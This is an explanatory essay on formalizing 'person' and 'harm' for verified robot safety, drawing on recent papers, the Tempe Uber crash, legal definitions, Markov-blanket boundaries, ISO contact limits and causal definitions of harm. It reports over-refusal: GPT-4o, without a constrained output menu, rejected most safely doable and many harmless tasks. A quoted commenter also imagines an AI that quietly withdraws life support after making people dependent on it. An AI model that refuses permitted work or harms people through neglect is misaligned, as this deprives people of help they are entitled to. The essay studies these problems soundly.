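NEUPRO, a system from September 2026, is close to a pure example of Level 4. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) have experts write the safety rules. One such rule is that a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding scissors and the scissors are close to a person. Object-detection software finds the objects in a camera image, and a small network gives each basic statement about them a truth value between 0 and 1. In the rules, "not" turns a value x into 1 − x, "and" multiplies values, and "or"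 takes a smoothed maximum. If "holding scissors" has the value 0.81 and "close to a person" has 0.9, the scene is unsafe to degree 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

Because every step is differentiable, the training scenes need labels only for whether they satisfy the rule. The error in the final answer passes back through the logic and adjusts the network for each predicate. This saves labelling, but the labels may not determine what each predicate means. If the scissors rule were the only one, a network that swapped "holding" and "close to" would fit the labels just as well, because the order of the factors doesn't change their product. Using the same predicate in several rules helps to fix its meaning.

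The tests used images of a real robot in seven kinds of situation. NEUPRO classified 92% of scenes correctly overall, compared with 55% for the better of two general vision-language models. In one test, holding a cup above a laptop was unsafe but holding a towel there was safe. NEUPRO, which had background knowledge about which objects are hard, classified every scene in that test correctly. Qwen3.5, one of the general models, labelled nearly every scene safe when it had no rules in its prompt. Both general models were small, with 9 and 4 billion parameters, so the comparison is little evidence of how leading models would perform.

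Ye, Liu and colleagues also tested eight of the predicates separately, but with only five images each, which is weak evidence for a safety claim. Even if a predicate is right on all five of five independent images, its error rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. They also note that when the object detector misses an object, NEUPRO has no information about it. If the detector misses a resident under a blanket, the rule about persons may never be applied.

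CORE also lets a model write the rules. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, gave a vision-language model the robot's camera image and four spatial operators, ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. Given an image of a wet-floor sign, the model might output AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as an unsafe region. Segmentation software then finds the sign's pixels and widens the area, and a depth camera places it on a floor map of 20-centimetre squares. A square counts as safe if at least half the observations of it were safe. Finally, a *control barrier function*, a mathematical condition that keeps a moving system inside a given region, changes the planned movement as little as possible.

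They ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. The system had to prevent the robot's original plan in the half of the trials where the plan was unsafe, and let it proceed in the other half, where it was safe.

| System | Successful trials | Failures from wrong rules | Failures from grounding | Failures from enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct rules given in advance | 98.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
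| CORE | 95.0% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Rules written before seeing the scene | 55.0% | 43.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0% | all | 0% | 0% |

On a real four-legged robot, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials. One failure came from an overcautious rule, and the others from objects that the system located or identified incorrectly. The control barrier function, the part with a mathematical guarantee, caused no failures in either experiment.

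Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that at least 90% of the robot's journeys will be safe. The guarantee depends on a function that gives the probability of detecting an unsafe region from a given distance. They calibrated this function on the vision-language model's results for 100 images from their own test settings, where the model identified unsafe regions correctly 85% of the time. The guarantee therefore combines a theorem about motion with a measurement that may not carry over to a building that looks different.

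Other systems restrict what the model can output. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model chooses from a fixed set of functions. One function rejects the task, and others name two objects and a relation to avoid. For a cup of coffee and a laptop, the relation is "avoid above", which the software turns into a column of forbidden space over the laptop. In simulation, the robot arm completed 81.4% of its tasks without entering a forbidden region, compared with 51.7% for obstacle avoidance alone.

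The menu greatly reduced overcaution. With it, the model rejected all 96 tasks that were dangerous in themselves, such as heating a metal cup in a microwave, and none of the others. Without it, the model still rejected all 96, but also rejected 78 of 93 tasks it could have done safely with care and 49 of 90 that were harmless. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model. In a separate comparison of hazard detection, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 86.2 and GPT-6 scored 96.2, so some errors of this kind will become less common as models improve.

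A fixed format also limits which meanings can be expressed. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use a language model to turn spoken instructions into a template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a distance and two speed limits. GPT-4o filled it in correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. But the template has no field for noise, so "be quiet around the bed" has to become an instruction to go slowly or keep away, and a robot with a noisy wheel could obey either one and still wake the patient.

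### What a proof about a learned predicate establishes

Suppose a network supplies the predicate Person and a verifier proves that the care robot never violates the rule. As with the mine rover's sensor, the proof covers only the people the network detects. If the network misses one resident in 200, the rule could fail to apply to about 50 of every 10,000 lifts. Most of those lifts might still be gentle, but the proof does not guarantee it.

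The figure of one in 200 would have to come from testing, and the limits of testing were the reason for using formal proof. The proof is still useful because it reduces a question about everything the robot might do to a question about how often a classifier misses people, which is much easier to test. It also shows which images matter, such as those of residents under blankets, on the floor or behind a curtain.

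Testing on ordinary images is not enough when something in the system selects for the classifier's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proxy may track our judgements of harm well in normal situations but diverge from them when a system optimizes for the proxy. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

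An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A planner considers 1,000 possible grips for each lift, of which 100 would injure the resident. A classifier passes all 900 harmless grips and has a 1% chance of passing each injurious one. On average, 901 grips pass, and one of them is injurious. If the planner picks at random from the grips that pass, it injures the resident in roughly 0.1% of lifts.

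Suppose that the planner picks the fastest grip that passes, and that the injurious grips are the fastest because they are rougher. It will choose an injurious grip whenever the classifier has passed at least one. If the classifier's mistakes are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The classifier is as accurate as before and the planner selects only for speed, but selecting for speed favors the injurious grips that the classifier wrongly passes.

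Hand-written proxies have the same weakness. If the force limit is 100 N, a robot that saves time by gripping harder will tend to grip at 99 N, even if grips that strong were rare when the care home chose the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to have a bounded level of satisfaction, so that a system can satisfy one completely. This removes the incentive to keep lowering a harm score, but it does not help with the gripping robot, whose incentive is to save time.

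A learned predicate is therefore the best choice for something that people recognize easily by sight, especially when the system gains little from the classifier's errors. Person fits this description better than Harmful does. A robot optimized for speed gains little when the classifier misses a resident, but it gains a lot when the classifier mistakes a rough grip for a gentle one.

### Keeping several readings

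The first two methods each give the word a single meaning. If several readings remain plausible, the guarantee may concern the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues describe a way to postpone the choice. They treat harm as a random variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A *theory* is a complete hypothesis about how the data arise, and each theory gives its own probability that H = 1. The system weights every theory by its probability given the data so far. Since the definition of harm can differ between theories, the weights can also represent uncertainty about what the word means.

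Suppose the care home has settled Person and Consented but is still considering three readings of Harmful. The weights and probabilities here are invented.

| Reading of "harmful" | Weight | Probability that a lift violates the rule | Weight × probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact force above 100 N | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Bruise or open wound within a day | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Skin in a worse state than if a nurse had done the lift | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

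The *weighted risk* is the sum of the last column, 0.0075. The *worst case* is the highest probability under any reading, 0.02. If the care home allows a risk of at most 0.01 per lift, the robot passes on the weighted risk but fails on the worst case.

Using the worst case means checking whether the risk is acceptable under each reading separately, which is less strict than requiring the robot to satisfy every reading at once. The probability that a lift violates at least one of the three readings is between 0.02 and 0.026, depending on how much the violations overlap.

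One argument for the weighted risk is that it changes with evidence. Suppose the staff discuss the incident at 9:40 and judge that the grip was harmful. This judgement had a probability of 0.1 if the force reading is right, 0.9 if the bruise reading is right and 0.5 if the comparison with a nurse is right. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives new weights of about 0.12, 0.64 and 0.24. The weighted risk rises to 0.014, and the robot now fails. The worst case is still 0.02, because it does not depend on the weights.

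That insensitivity is also the main objection to the worst case. If anybody proposes a reading under which every touch is harmful, the worst case becomes 1 and the robot can't lift anyone, however few people take the reading seriously. Not lifting residents can also harm them, since they may develop pressure sores if they stay in bed all day.

Bengio and colleagues argue for using the worst case by imagining a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The correct member may lose a vote, but if the committee acts on the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, the true risk cannot be higher than that estimate.

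This argument is particularly strong when the uncertainty concerns meaning, because the same reading applies to every lift, so a mistake about the meaning does not average out over many lifts the way bad luck does. Over 1,000 lifts, the expected number of violations is 1 if harm means excessive force, 20 if it means bruising, and 5 if it means doing worse than a nurse. The weighted risk of 0.0075 gives 7.5, which is not the expected number under any of these readings.

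Bengio and colleagues look for a rule between these two. They rank the theories by weight, keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it, and take the worst case among those they keep. With the original weights, the three fractions are 0.5/0.5 = 1, 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.2/1 = 0.2. If α is 0.1, all three readings remain and the risk is 0.02. If α is 0.4, only the force reading remains and the risk is 0.001. So although the rule is meant to be cautious, it can be more lenient than the weighted average if α is set too high.

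They prove that if α is less than δ times the initial weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never drops out and the worst case is an upper bound. To have 95% confidence whichever of the three readings is right, the care home needs an α below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The theorem also requires the true theory to start with some weight. Pain is not among the three readings, so if "harmful" really means painful, neither rule gives any guarantee.

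They tested the rules in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown payoffs, and an unusually high payoff makes the game explode. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated risk is above a limit. Over 10,000 games, the cautious rule with a small α prevented most explosions but blocked almost every move. With α close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as the weighted risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Because an explosion has an exact definition, the experiment tests how the rules handle uncertainty about facts rather than about meaning. One of the paper's open problems is how to turn a natural-language description of harm into a distribution over formal readings.

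More data will not always settle which reading is right. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which H means that harm occurred with one in which H means that somebody recorded harm. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. The weighted risk then continues to depend on the starting weights, whereas the cautious rule with a small enough α still takes both theories into account. More data also cannot settle some disagreements about what a word means. If half the residents count a painless bruise as harm and half don't, observing more bruises will not show who is right, and the weights reflect a decision by whoever has the authority to set them.

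The choice between the two rules should depend on what happens when the robot refuses. For a routine lift, a nurse can take over after a delay of a few minutes, so the worst-case test is better. That test should cover every reading held by a substantial group of residents or staff. When a resident is already sliding out of her chair, every option may fail the test. The robot then has to compare the weighted risk of catching her with that of letting her fall, even though the care home's rule mentions only contact.

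## Person: what counts as one, and where one ends

The glossary for the care-home rule defines Person(b) as "b is a living human being". A nurse can apply that, but it leaves the world model to determine whether the b who said yes at 9:00 is the b whose forearm the robot held at 9:40, and where b ends and the chair begins. So "person" raises three separate questions, and software can get one of them wrong while getting the other two right. *Membership* is whether a body counts as a person. *Identity* is whether it is the same body the system was tracking a minute ago. *Extent* is which things count as part of it, such as clothing, a prosthesis or a wheelchair.

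| Question | Variables | Usual choice | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Detector score, class label | A body is a person if its score for "human" exceeds a cut-off | A blanket lowers a resident's score, while a mannequin scores high |
| Identity | Track number, past positions | A new detection continues a track if it lies close to where the track was heading | Two residents pass behind a screen and their tracks swap |
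| Extent | Outline in the camera image | Whatever lies inside the outline | The outline takes in a coat on the chair or leaves out a catheter tube |

A membership error makes the "if" part of the rule false, so the rule no longer protects the resident. An identity error can make Consented true of the wrong body. Suppose two residents share a room, one says yes at 9:00, and they swap chairs while a curtain blocks the camera. The robot then lifts the second resident because the first one said yes, even though it correctly recognized both of them as people.

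Whether Contact occurs depends on what counts as part of the person. If the robot shoves an occupied wheelchair and the resident falls out, it has touched neither her body nor her clothing, so under the glossary there was no contact and no violation. Counting the chair as part of her fixes this, but then NewMark needs rewriting, because it requires a bruise "where the robot pressed", and the robot pressed on an armrest. What counts as part of her also changes over time. A prosthetic leg is part of the resident while she wears it, since a hard grip on it can twist the socket against her skin, but it is probably just an object once she takes it off at night.

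### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV running software that Uber was developing, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour at night. The woman was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the impact from the car's data.

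The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted where the object would go from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the past positions. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it assumed that the object was standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

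| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
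| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path |

A program needs at least two positions to detect that somebody is moving. Each change of class left the software with only one position, so it usually predicted no movement. When a class lasted long enough to build up some history, the software also assumed the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, so it predicted travel along the road instead of across it.

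Going by the NTSB's figures, the car was about 46 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer do so in time. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

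The classifier was only one of the causes. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that she would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. Uber's setup also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

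The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The question of where a person ends also arises, because the software was tracking the woman and a bicycle as one object and had to give the pair a single label. Under the *Arizona Revised Statutes*, a pedestrian is any person afoot, so the bicycle did not change her legal status.

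The identity error was the easiest to avoid. A body remains the same body when software relabels it, and after the crash Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changes. The history is useful even if the new label is wrong, because a "vehicle" that has moved sideways at walking pace for three seconds will probably keep doing so. The condition for "same body" should therefore not depend on the class.

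Some engineers would drop the classes too. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list, argued that a car needs only two classes: things that pose a collision hazard and things it may run into, such as plastic bags. This cautious rule is sensible for a car, which should avoid hitting anything solid. The care robot can't use it, because its job is to touch people, and it must push mattresses and laundry bags in ways that it must not push a resident.

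### What the law means by "person"

The US Dictionary Act's definition of "person" would not suit the care robot's model. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rules of Construction* (2012), governs how words in Acts of Congress are interpreted. It defines "person" to include corporations, partnerships and societies as well as individuals, unless the context indicates otherwise. This is useful for deciding who must obey a statute, but in the robot's model it would make the company that owns the home a person, even though a company has no body for the robot to grip. A verifier also cannot evaluate "unless the context indicates otherwise", because the phrase relies on a judge's understanding.

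Another section of the Act is closer to a recognition rule. It counts every infant born alive as a person and lists observable signs of live birth: breathing, a beating heart, a pulsating umbilical cord or definite movement of voluntary muscles. But these signs can't be used to decide when someone stops being a person. A resident in cardiac arrest might show none of them, and the robot should be especially reluctant to withdraw protection from her.

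The EU's Machinery Regulation defines an "exposed person" as "any person wholly or partially in a danger zone". A danger zone is any zone in or around a machine where a person faces a risk to health or safety. The wording comes from the older *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006). The definitions of both terms use "person" without explaining what counts as one. The word "partially" makes clear that an arm inside the zone is enough. Whether a sleeve or a wheelchair is enough depends on where a person ends, which the definition leaves open.

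The regulation partly avoids the question of what counts as a person. Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices to detect "any human, domestic animal or any other obstacle" that could create a risk, or both if the risk assessment shows both are needed. Like Driscoll's two classes, this works for machines that should keep clear of everything.

Arizona law addresses where a person ends, but only for traffic. The Arizona Legislature's *Persons in wheelchairs or on electric personal assistive mobility devices* gives a person operating a wheelchair the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except where a provision by its nature cannot apply. This determines which traffic rules the person follows, but not whether a robot that takes hold of the wheelchair has taken hold of the person.

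Each definition was good enough for its purpose because its readers could already recognize a human being. The care robot's model has to include a way to do this.

### Finding persons by structure

Another proposal is to search the model for things organized the way living beings are, instead of describing what people look like. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, uses *boundary* to mean an approximate causal separation between regions. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch's examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. David Dalrymple, the first-named author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who writes online as "davidad", hopes to state part of a safety specification as a ban on violating such boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says the ultimate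 goal is to formalize bans on doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation.

The mathematical tool is the *Markov blanket*. A set of variables is a Markov blanket around something if, once you know their values, the rest of the world tells you nothing more about what is inside:

> P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket)

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* explains how Critch extends this to systems that change over time. The blanket has two parts. The senses S are the features that the outside mostly controls, such as pressure on the skin, and the actions A are those that the inside mostly controls, such as the muscles. V stands for the inside and E for the environment, and a prime marks the next time step. Nothing gets in except through the senses if

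> P(V′, A′ | V, A, S, E) = P(V′, A′ | V, A, S)

and nothing gets out except through the actions if

> P(S′, E′ | V, A, S, E) = P(S′, E′ | A, S, E).

The blanket is *directed* because influence flows inward through S and outward through A. Real bodies satisfy these equations only approximately, so Critch measures how far they deviate. *Infiltration* is the number of bits of information E provides about V′ and A′ beyond what V, A and S already provide, and *exfiltration* is the same measure for the outward direction. To count as living, a system must also make decisions that keep this arrangement going, which rules out a thermos flask or a mannequin.

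In an invented example, time passes in seconds and every variable is 0 or 1. A robot tosses a fair coin each second to decide whether to press on somebody's arm (E). The skin is under pressure (S) if the robot pressed a second earlier, the nerves fire (V) if the skin was under pressure a second earlier, and the arm pulls away (A) if the nerves fired a second earlier. Infiltration is zero because, once we know whether the skin is under pressure now, knowing whether the robot is pressing now tells us nothing more about whether the nerves will fire in the next second.

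Now suppose the robot's coin also controls an electrical stimulator that can bypass the skin. In some randomly chosen seconds, the nerves respond directly to the robot instead of to the skin.

| How often the nerves respond directly | Chance that they fire next, with no pressure on the skin: robot idle | Same, robot active | Infiltration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| One second in ten | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 bits |
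| Always | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |

The main attraction of this approach is that it doesn't mention faces, legs or any other human feature. A blanket over a resident's legs changes her detector score but not the causal separation between her body and the room. The approach might also work in a learned world model whose variables no human chose and where nothing is labelled "human". Dalrymple has this use in mind when describing boundaries as a way to specify a core safety property relative to "alien and shifting predictive ontologies". That property would imply at least that nobody dies.

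The search finds many things that aren't persons. Cells, houseplants, cats and companies all have boundaries, and Critch's own examples include nations. A commenter on the compilation points out that people intrude on the boundaries of animals and organizations all the time. Dalrymple answers that the boundaries that matter are, to a first approximation, those around moral patients, namely humans, and that humans should help to build the model's list of objects. That is reasonable, but people would still be deciding what counts as a person.

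Structure does not give a single answer about where a person ends either. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) use Markov blankets to examine where a mind ends. They conclude that its boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes includes items in the environment. One boundary could therefore be a resident's skin, while another could also enclose her wheelchair, and somebody has to choose between them.

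A real blanket is also inexact: it leaks, because heat, sound and magnetic fields pass between a body and its surroundings. Measuring the leak in bits is a good reply, but somebody then has to decide how many bits are too many, which is the same cut-off problem that "harmful" had with contact force. The number of bits also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to different histories. In a model where nobody ever fires a gun, skin has no infiltration from bullets. And if the variables describe fixed places in a room, the blanket has to move to different variables whenever the resident walks. Variables that follow her body would avoid this, but defining them requires an answer to the identity question.

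The most serious objection to a safety rule based on boundaries is that harm can occur without a boundary crossing. The same commenter imagines an AI that automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive, all without crossing anyone's boundary. One reply in the discussion is that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and so a violation. This stretches "crossing" well beyond the causal definition. Dalrymple replies, more convincingly, that boundaries are not sufficient for safety and that a specification would also need items such as clean air and clean water.

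The grip at 9:40 shows that the gap isn't limited to neglect. The robot's force acted on the resident's skin, and the pressure on her skin then broke small blood vessels underneath. If the model's time steps are short enough to register the pressure first, the influence went in through S, the permitted route, and infiltration was zero. By this measure a caress and a bruising grip are alike. Only damage severe enough to stop the body from maintaining itself would clearly register, and a bruise is nowhere near that. (There are also crossings that do no wrong, such as a surgeon's incision with the patient's permission.)

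Another commenter, on the exchange with Dalrymple, asks when a fetus gets its own boundary and how much of a toxin one can feed somebody before it counts as a violation. The Dictionary Act deliberately leaves legal status before birth open, and it is hard to see how mutual information could settle it. The care home's model has seven variables, none of them for anything inside a body, so it has no blanket to find.

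### A recognition rule for the care home

The care home is better off with written rules for the three questions, plus an instruction for cases of doubt. The version below is invented.

| Term | Recognition rule | When the robot is in doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person(b) | b is a human being, moving or still, visible or under covers, whom no doctor has declared dead | Treat b as a person until staff confirm otherwise |
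| SameBody(b, t, b′, t′) | b at time t and b′ at time t′ are the same human being, whatever class the software gives them | Keep the path for predicting movement, but disregard any earlier yes |
| PartOf(x, b, t) | At time t, b is wearing x, or x is fixed to b's body, or x is a chair or sling holding b's weight | Count x as part of b |

Contact(c, b) then covers pressing on b or on anything that is part of b. With the detector score of 0.72, the resident under the blanket counts as a person, so the rule applies to the grip. Settling the meaning of "person" reduces the 36 specifications to 12. The robot violated six of them, or four if a nurse's grip would have bruised her just as badly.

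The instruction to assume a person follows from the costs. Let p be the probability that a body is a person, M the cost of missing a person and F the cost of treating something else as one. Treating the body as a person has the lower expected cost when

> p > F / (F + M).

A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if mistaking a mannequin for a resident is as bad as mistaking a resident for a mannequin, and 0.9 is right only if it is nine times as bad, which nobody at the care home would accept. If missing a resident is 99 times as bad as the opposite error, the cut-off should be 0.01. These figures assume the detector's score is a real probability, which somebody would have to check.

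Suppose staff are practising routine lifts with a mannequin and the robot treats it as a person. The robot asks it for permission, gets no reply and calls a nurse, who loses only a few minutes. Other false alarms can be more serious. Uber worried that they would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres, and its test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents, 25 of which were rear-end crashes where another vehicle hit the test car. If the care robot is carrying a resident in a sling and stops because a coat on a hook might be a person, the resident is left hanging. The robot should go slowly around the coat instead, and a higher cut-off for a full stop makes sense here.

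Which identity mistake is safer depends on what the robot uses the history for. In Tempe, the dangerous mistake was treating one woman as a series of new objects, which made the software lose her path. For permission, it is more dangerous to treat two residents as one, because the robot may then lift somebody who never agreed. Treating one resident as two only makes it ask her the same question again. So when the robot is unsure whether two sightings are of the same person, the table's rule is to keep the path and disregard the earlier permission.

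Mistakes about where a person ends also differ in severity. If the robot counts a resident's wheelchair as part of her when it is parked and empty, it makes an unnecessary request. If it excludes the wheelchair while she is sitting in it, the robot can tip her onto the floor without this counting as "contact".

The robot should also log its answers to the three questions separately. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse forklift whose emergency brake fails to engage because its AI does not recognize a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. No record exists that could show the driver whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Uber's car did keep such a record, and without it the NTSB could hardly have discovered that the software kept discarding the woman's path.

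## Harm: compared with what, and measured how

The care home still has four possible definitions of "harmful": two force limits, a bruise or open wound within a day, and a comparison with a nurse's lift. Factory-robot engineers have long used limits on contact, and their published limits are the obvious place to start.

### Limits that robot and car engineers use

A factory robot that works beside people without a fence has to stay under contact limits that vary with the part of the body. The limits appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), an information sheet from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists them. These are some of the values for a body part that the robot clamps:

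| Body region | Force limit (N) | Peak pressure limit (N/cm²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 65 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 to 130 |
| Chest | 140 | 120 to 170 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 180 to 190 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220 to 250 |

The robot must meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. A sharp edge can hurt with little force because it concentrates that force on a small area, while a padded arm can overload deeper tissue or knock somebody over at low pressure. Both limits double for a brief bump in free space, except on the head and face. Designers should rule out contact there as far as possible.

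The definition includes how engineers measure the force. They mount the sensor on a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body region (40 newtons per millimetre for the forearm), take at least 1,000 readings a second and filter out frequencies above 100 Hz. With a softer spring or a different filter, the same bump could give a different peak force.

The two columns also rest on different ideas of harm, with the pressure limits based on pain and the force limits on injury. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 people and recorded the point at which pressure became painful. The limit is the third quartile of the results. If "third quartile" has its usual meaning, about three in four subjects had begun to feel pain at or below the limit. The insurers' research institute drew the force limits from 180 publications, aiming to stay below grade 1, the mildest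 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes the onset of injury as swelling or a minor bruise and reports later experiments with the Fraunhofer research organization to check the older limits.

The care robot's 90 N grip bruised the resident, although it was well below the 160 N limit for the forearm. It would have broken the pressure limit only if the whole force had fallen on about half a square centimetre. The bruise doesn't contradict DGUV's sheet, which covers only industrial robots and excludes household, service and medical ones. An engineer who uses its numbers for a care home is assuming that a resident's skin is as tough as that of the people the numbers are based on. Even for one person, the threshold depends on the size and shape of the contact area, according to evidence cited in DGUV (2019), a follow-up study.

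The sheet lists mental strain and the operator's state of health as factors employers should consider, but it sets no limit for either. A robot that terrifies a resident without squeezing her, or that breaks her glasses, still meets every limit in the table.

These contact limits may change. Inmotion's vendor guide *Cobot Safety* reports that they became part of the main standard for robot systems, ISO 10218-2, in 2025. *Collaborative Safety*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a new ISO document about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft with limits for machinery in general, went back to its committee.

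Car engineers grade injuries instead of setting a limit. Their standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, has four severity classes, which Automotive IQ's *Car safety* summarizes:

| Class | Injuries |
| --- | --- |
| S0 | none |
| S1 | light to moderate |
| S2 | severe to life-threatening, survival probable |
| S3 | life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal |

Engineers combine the class with how likely the situation is and how well the driver could control it. The result determines how strictly they have to develop and test the part. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of headlights that fail at night on a winding country road. It also notes that ISO 26262 defines the classes by reference to the AIS. On this scale the resident's bruise would be S1, while a night of fear or the loss of her savings would be S0. The relevant part of the standard,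 ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), also leaves out "nominal performance", or how well a system works when nothing is broken. That would exclude the care robot's grip at 9:40, because the robot had no fault and gripped her as its designers intended.

Neither standard compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A 90 N grip gets the same result whether the robot grabbed a resident for no reason or caught her as she fell.

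### Harm relative to a default utility

Two formal definitions of harm include a comparison. Both need a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that determine each variable from its causes. Such a model lets us evaluate a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. We keep the background facts, replace one variable's equation with a chosen value, and recompute every variable that depends on that one.

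*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds three things to the causal model. An outcome variable O covers everything about the result that matters to the person. A utility function u gives each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A default utility d sets the level below which a result can count as harm.

Suppose somebody took action x and the outcome was o. The action *harmed* a person if there is an alternative action x′ for which two conditions hold:

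- **H1:** u(o) < d.
- **H2:** Taking x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

It *strictly harmed* the person if the same alternative also satisfies a third condition:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have had.

The word "caused" in H2 has its own definition, again with three clauses:

- **AC1:** x and o both happened.
- **AC2:** If we change x to x′ while holding some set W of other variables at the values they actually had, the outcome is o′. The set W may be empty.
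- **AC3:** x has no superfluous parts. If an action consists of pressing two buttons and one would have done, pressing both is not the cause.

When W is empty, AC2 tests whether the outcome would have been different without the action. This test can miss a cause when a second threat would have led to the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so by this test the heart attack did him no harm. AC2 also lets us hold "the cannonball kills him" at its actual value, false. Without the heart attack he then lives, so the heart attack counts as a cause of his death.

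H1 separates harming somebody from failing to benefit them. When a diner leaves no tip, the waiter is worse off than if the diner had tipped. Beckers and colleagues think this harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are a normal part of income, but not in a European country where nobody expects them. The actions, outcomes and utilities can be the same in both cases, so only the default can explain the difference.

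To apply this to the incident, we need utilities, which are invented here:

| Action | Outcome | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nurse lifts the resident | no mark | 1.0 |
| The robot lifts her | bruise | 0.8 |
| She stays in bed | pressure sore | 0.6 |

Let the default utility be 0.9. The robot's lift satisfies H1, because 0.8 is less than 0.9. Whether it satisfies H2 depends on the actions in the model. If the only alternative is to leave her in bed, that outcome is worse, so the robot did not harm her. If the model also includes a nurse's lift, the robot's choice caused a utility of 0.8 rather than 1.0, and the robot strictly harmed her. If the default is 0.7, H1 fails and the robot did not harm her in either model.

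| Actions in the model | Default 0.9 | Default 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot lifts her, or she stays in bed | no harm | no harm |
| The same, plus a nurse lifts her | strict harm | no harm |

Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the model offers only this rescue or letting Betty drown, Veronica did no harm. If it also offers a rescue without a broken arm, the verdict depends on whether the default is getting out uninjured or drowning. They regard this flexibility as a strength, because people can see exactly what they disagree about. That is reasonable, but the flexibility also gives the person who writes the model a good deal of power. For example, a manufacturer could remove every bruise from the robot's record of harm by leaving nurses out of the list of actions.

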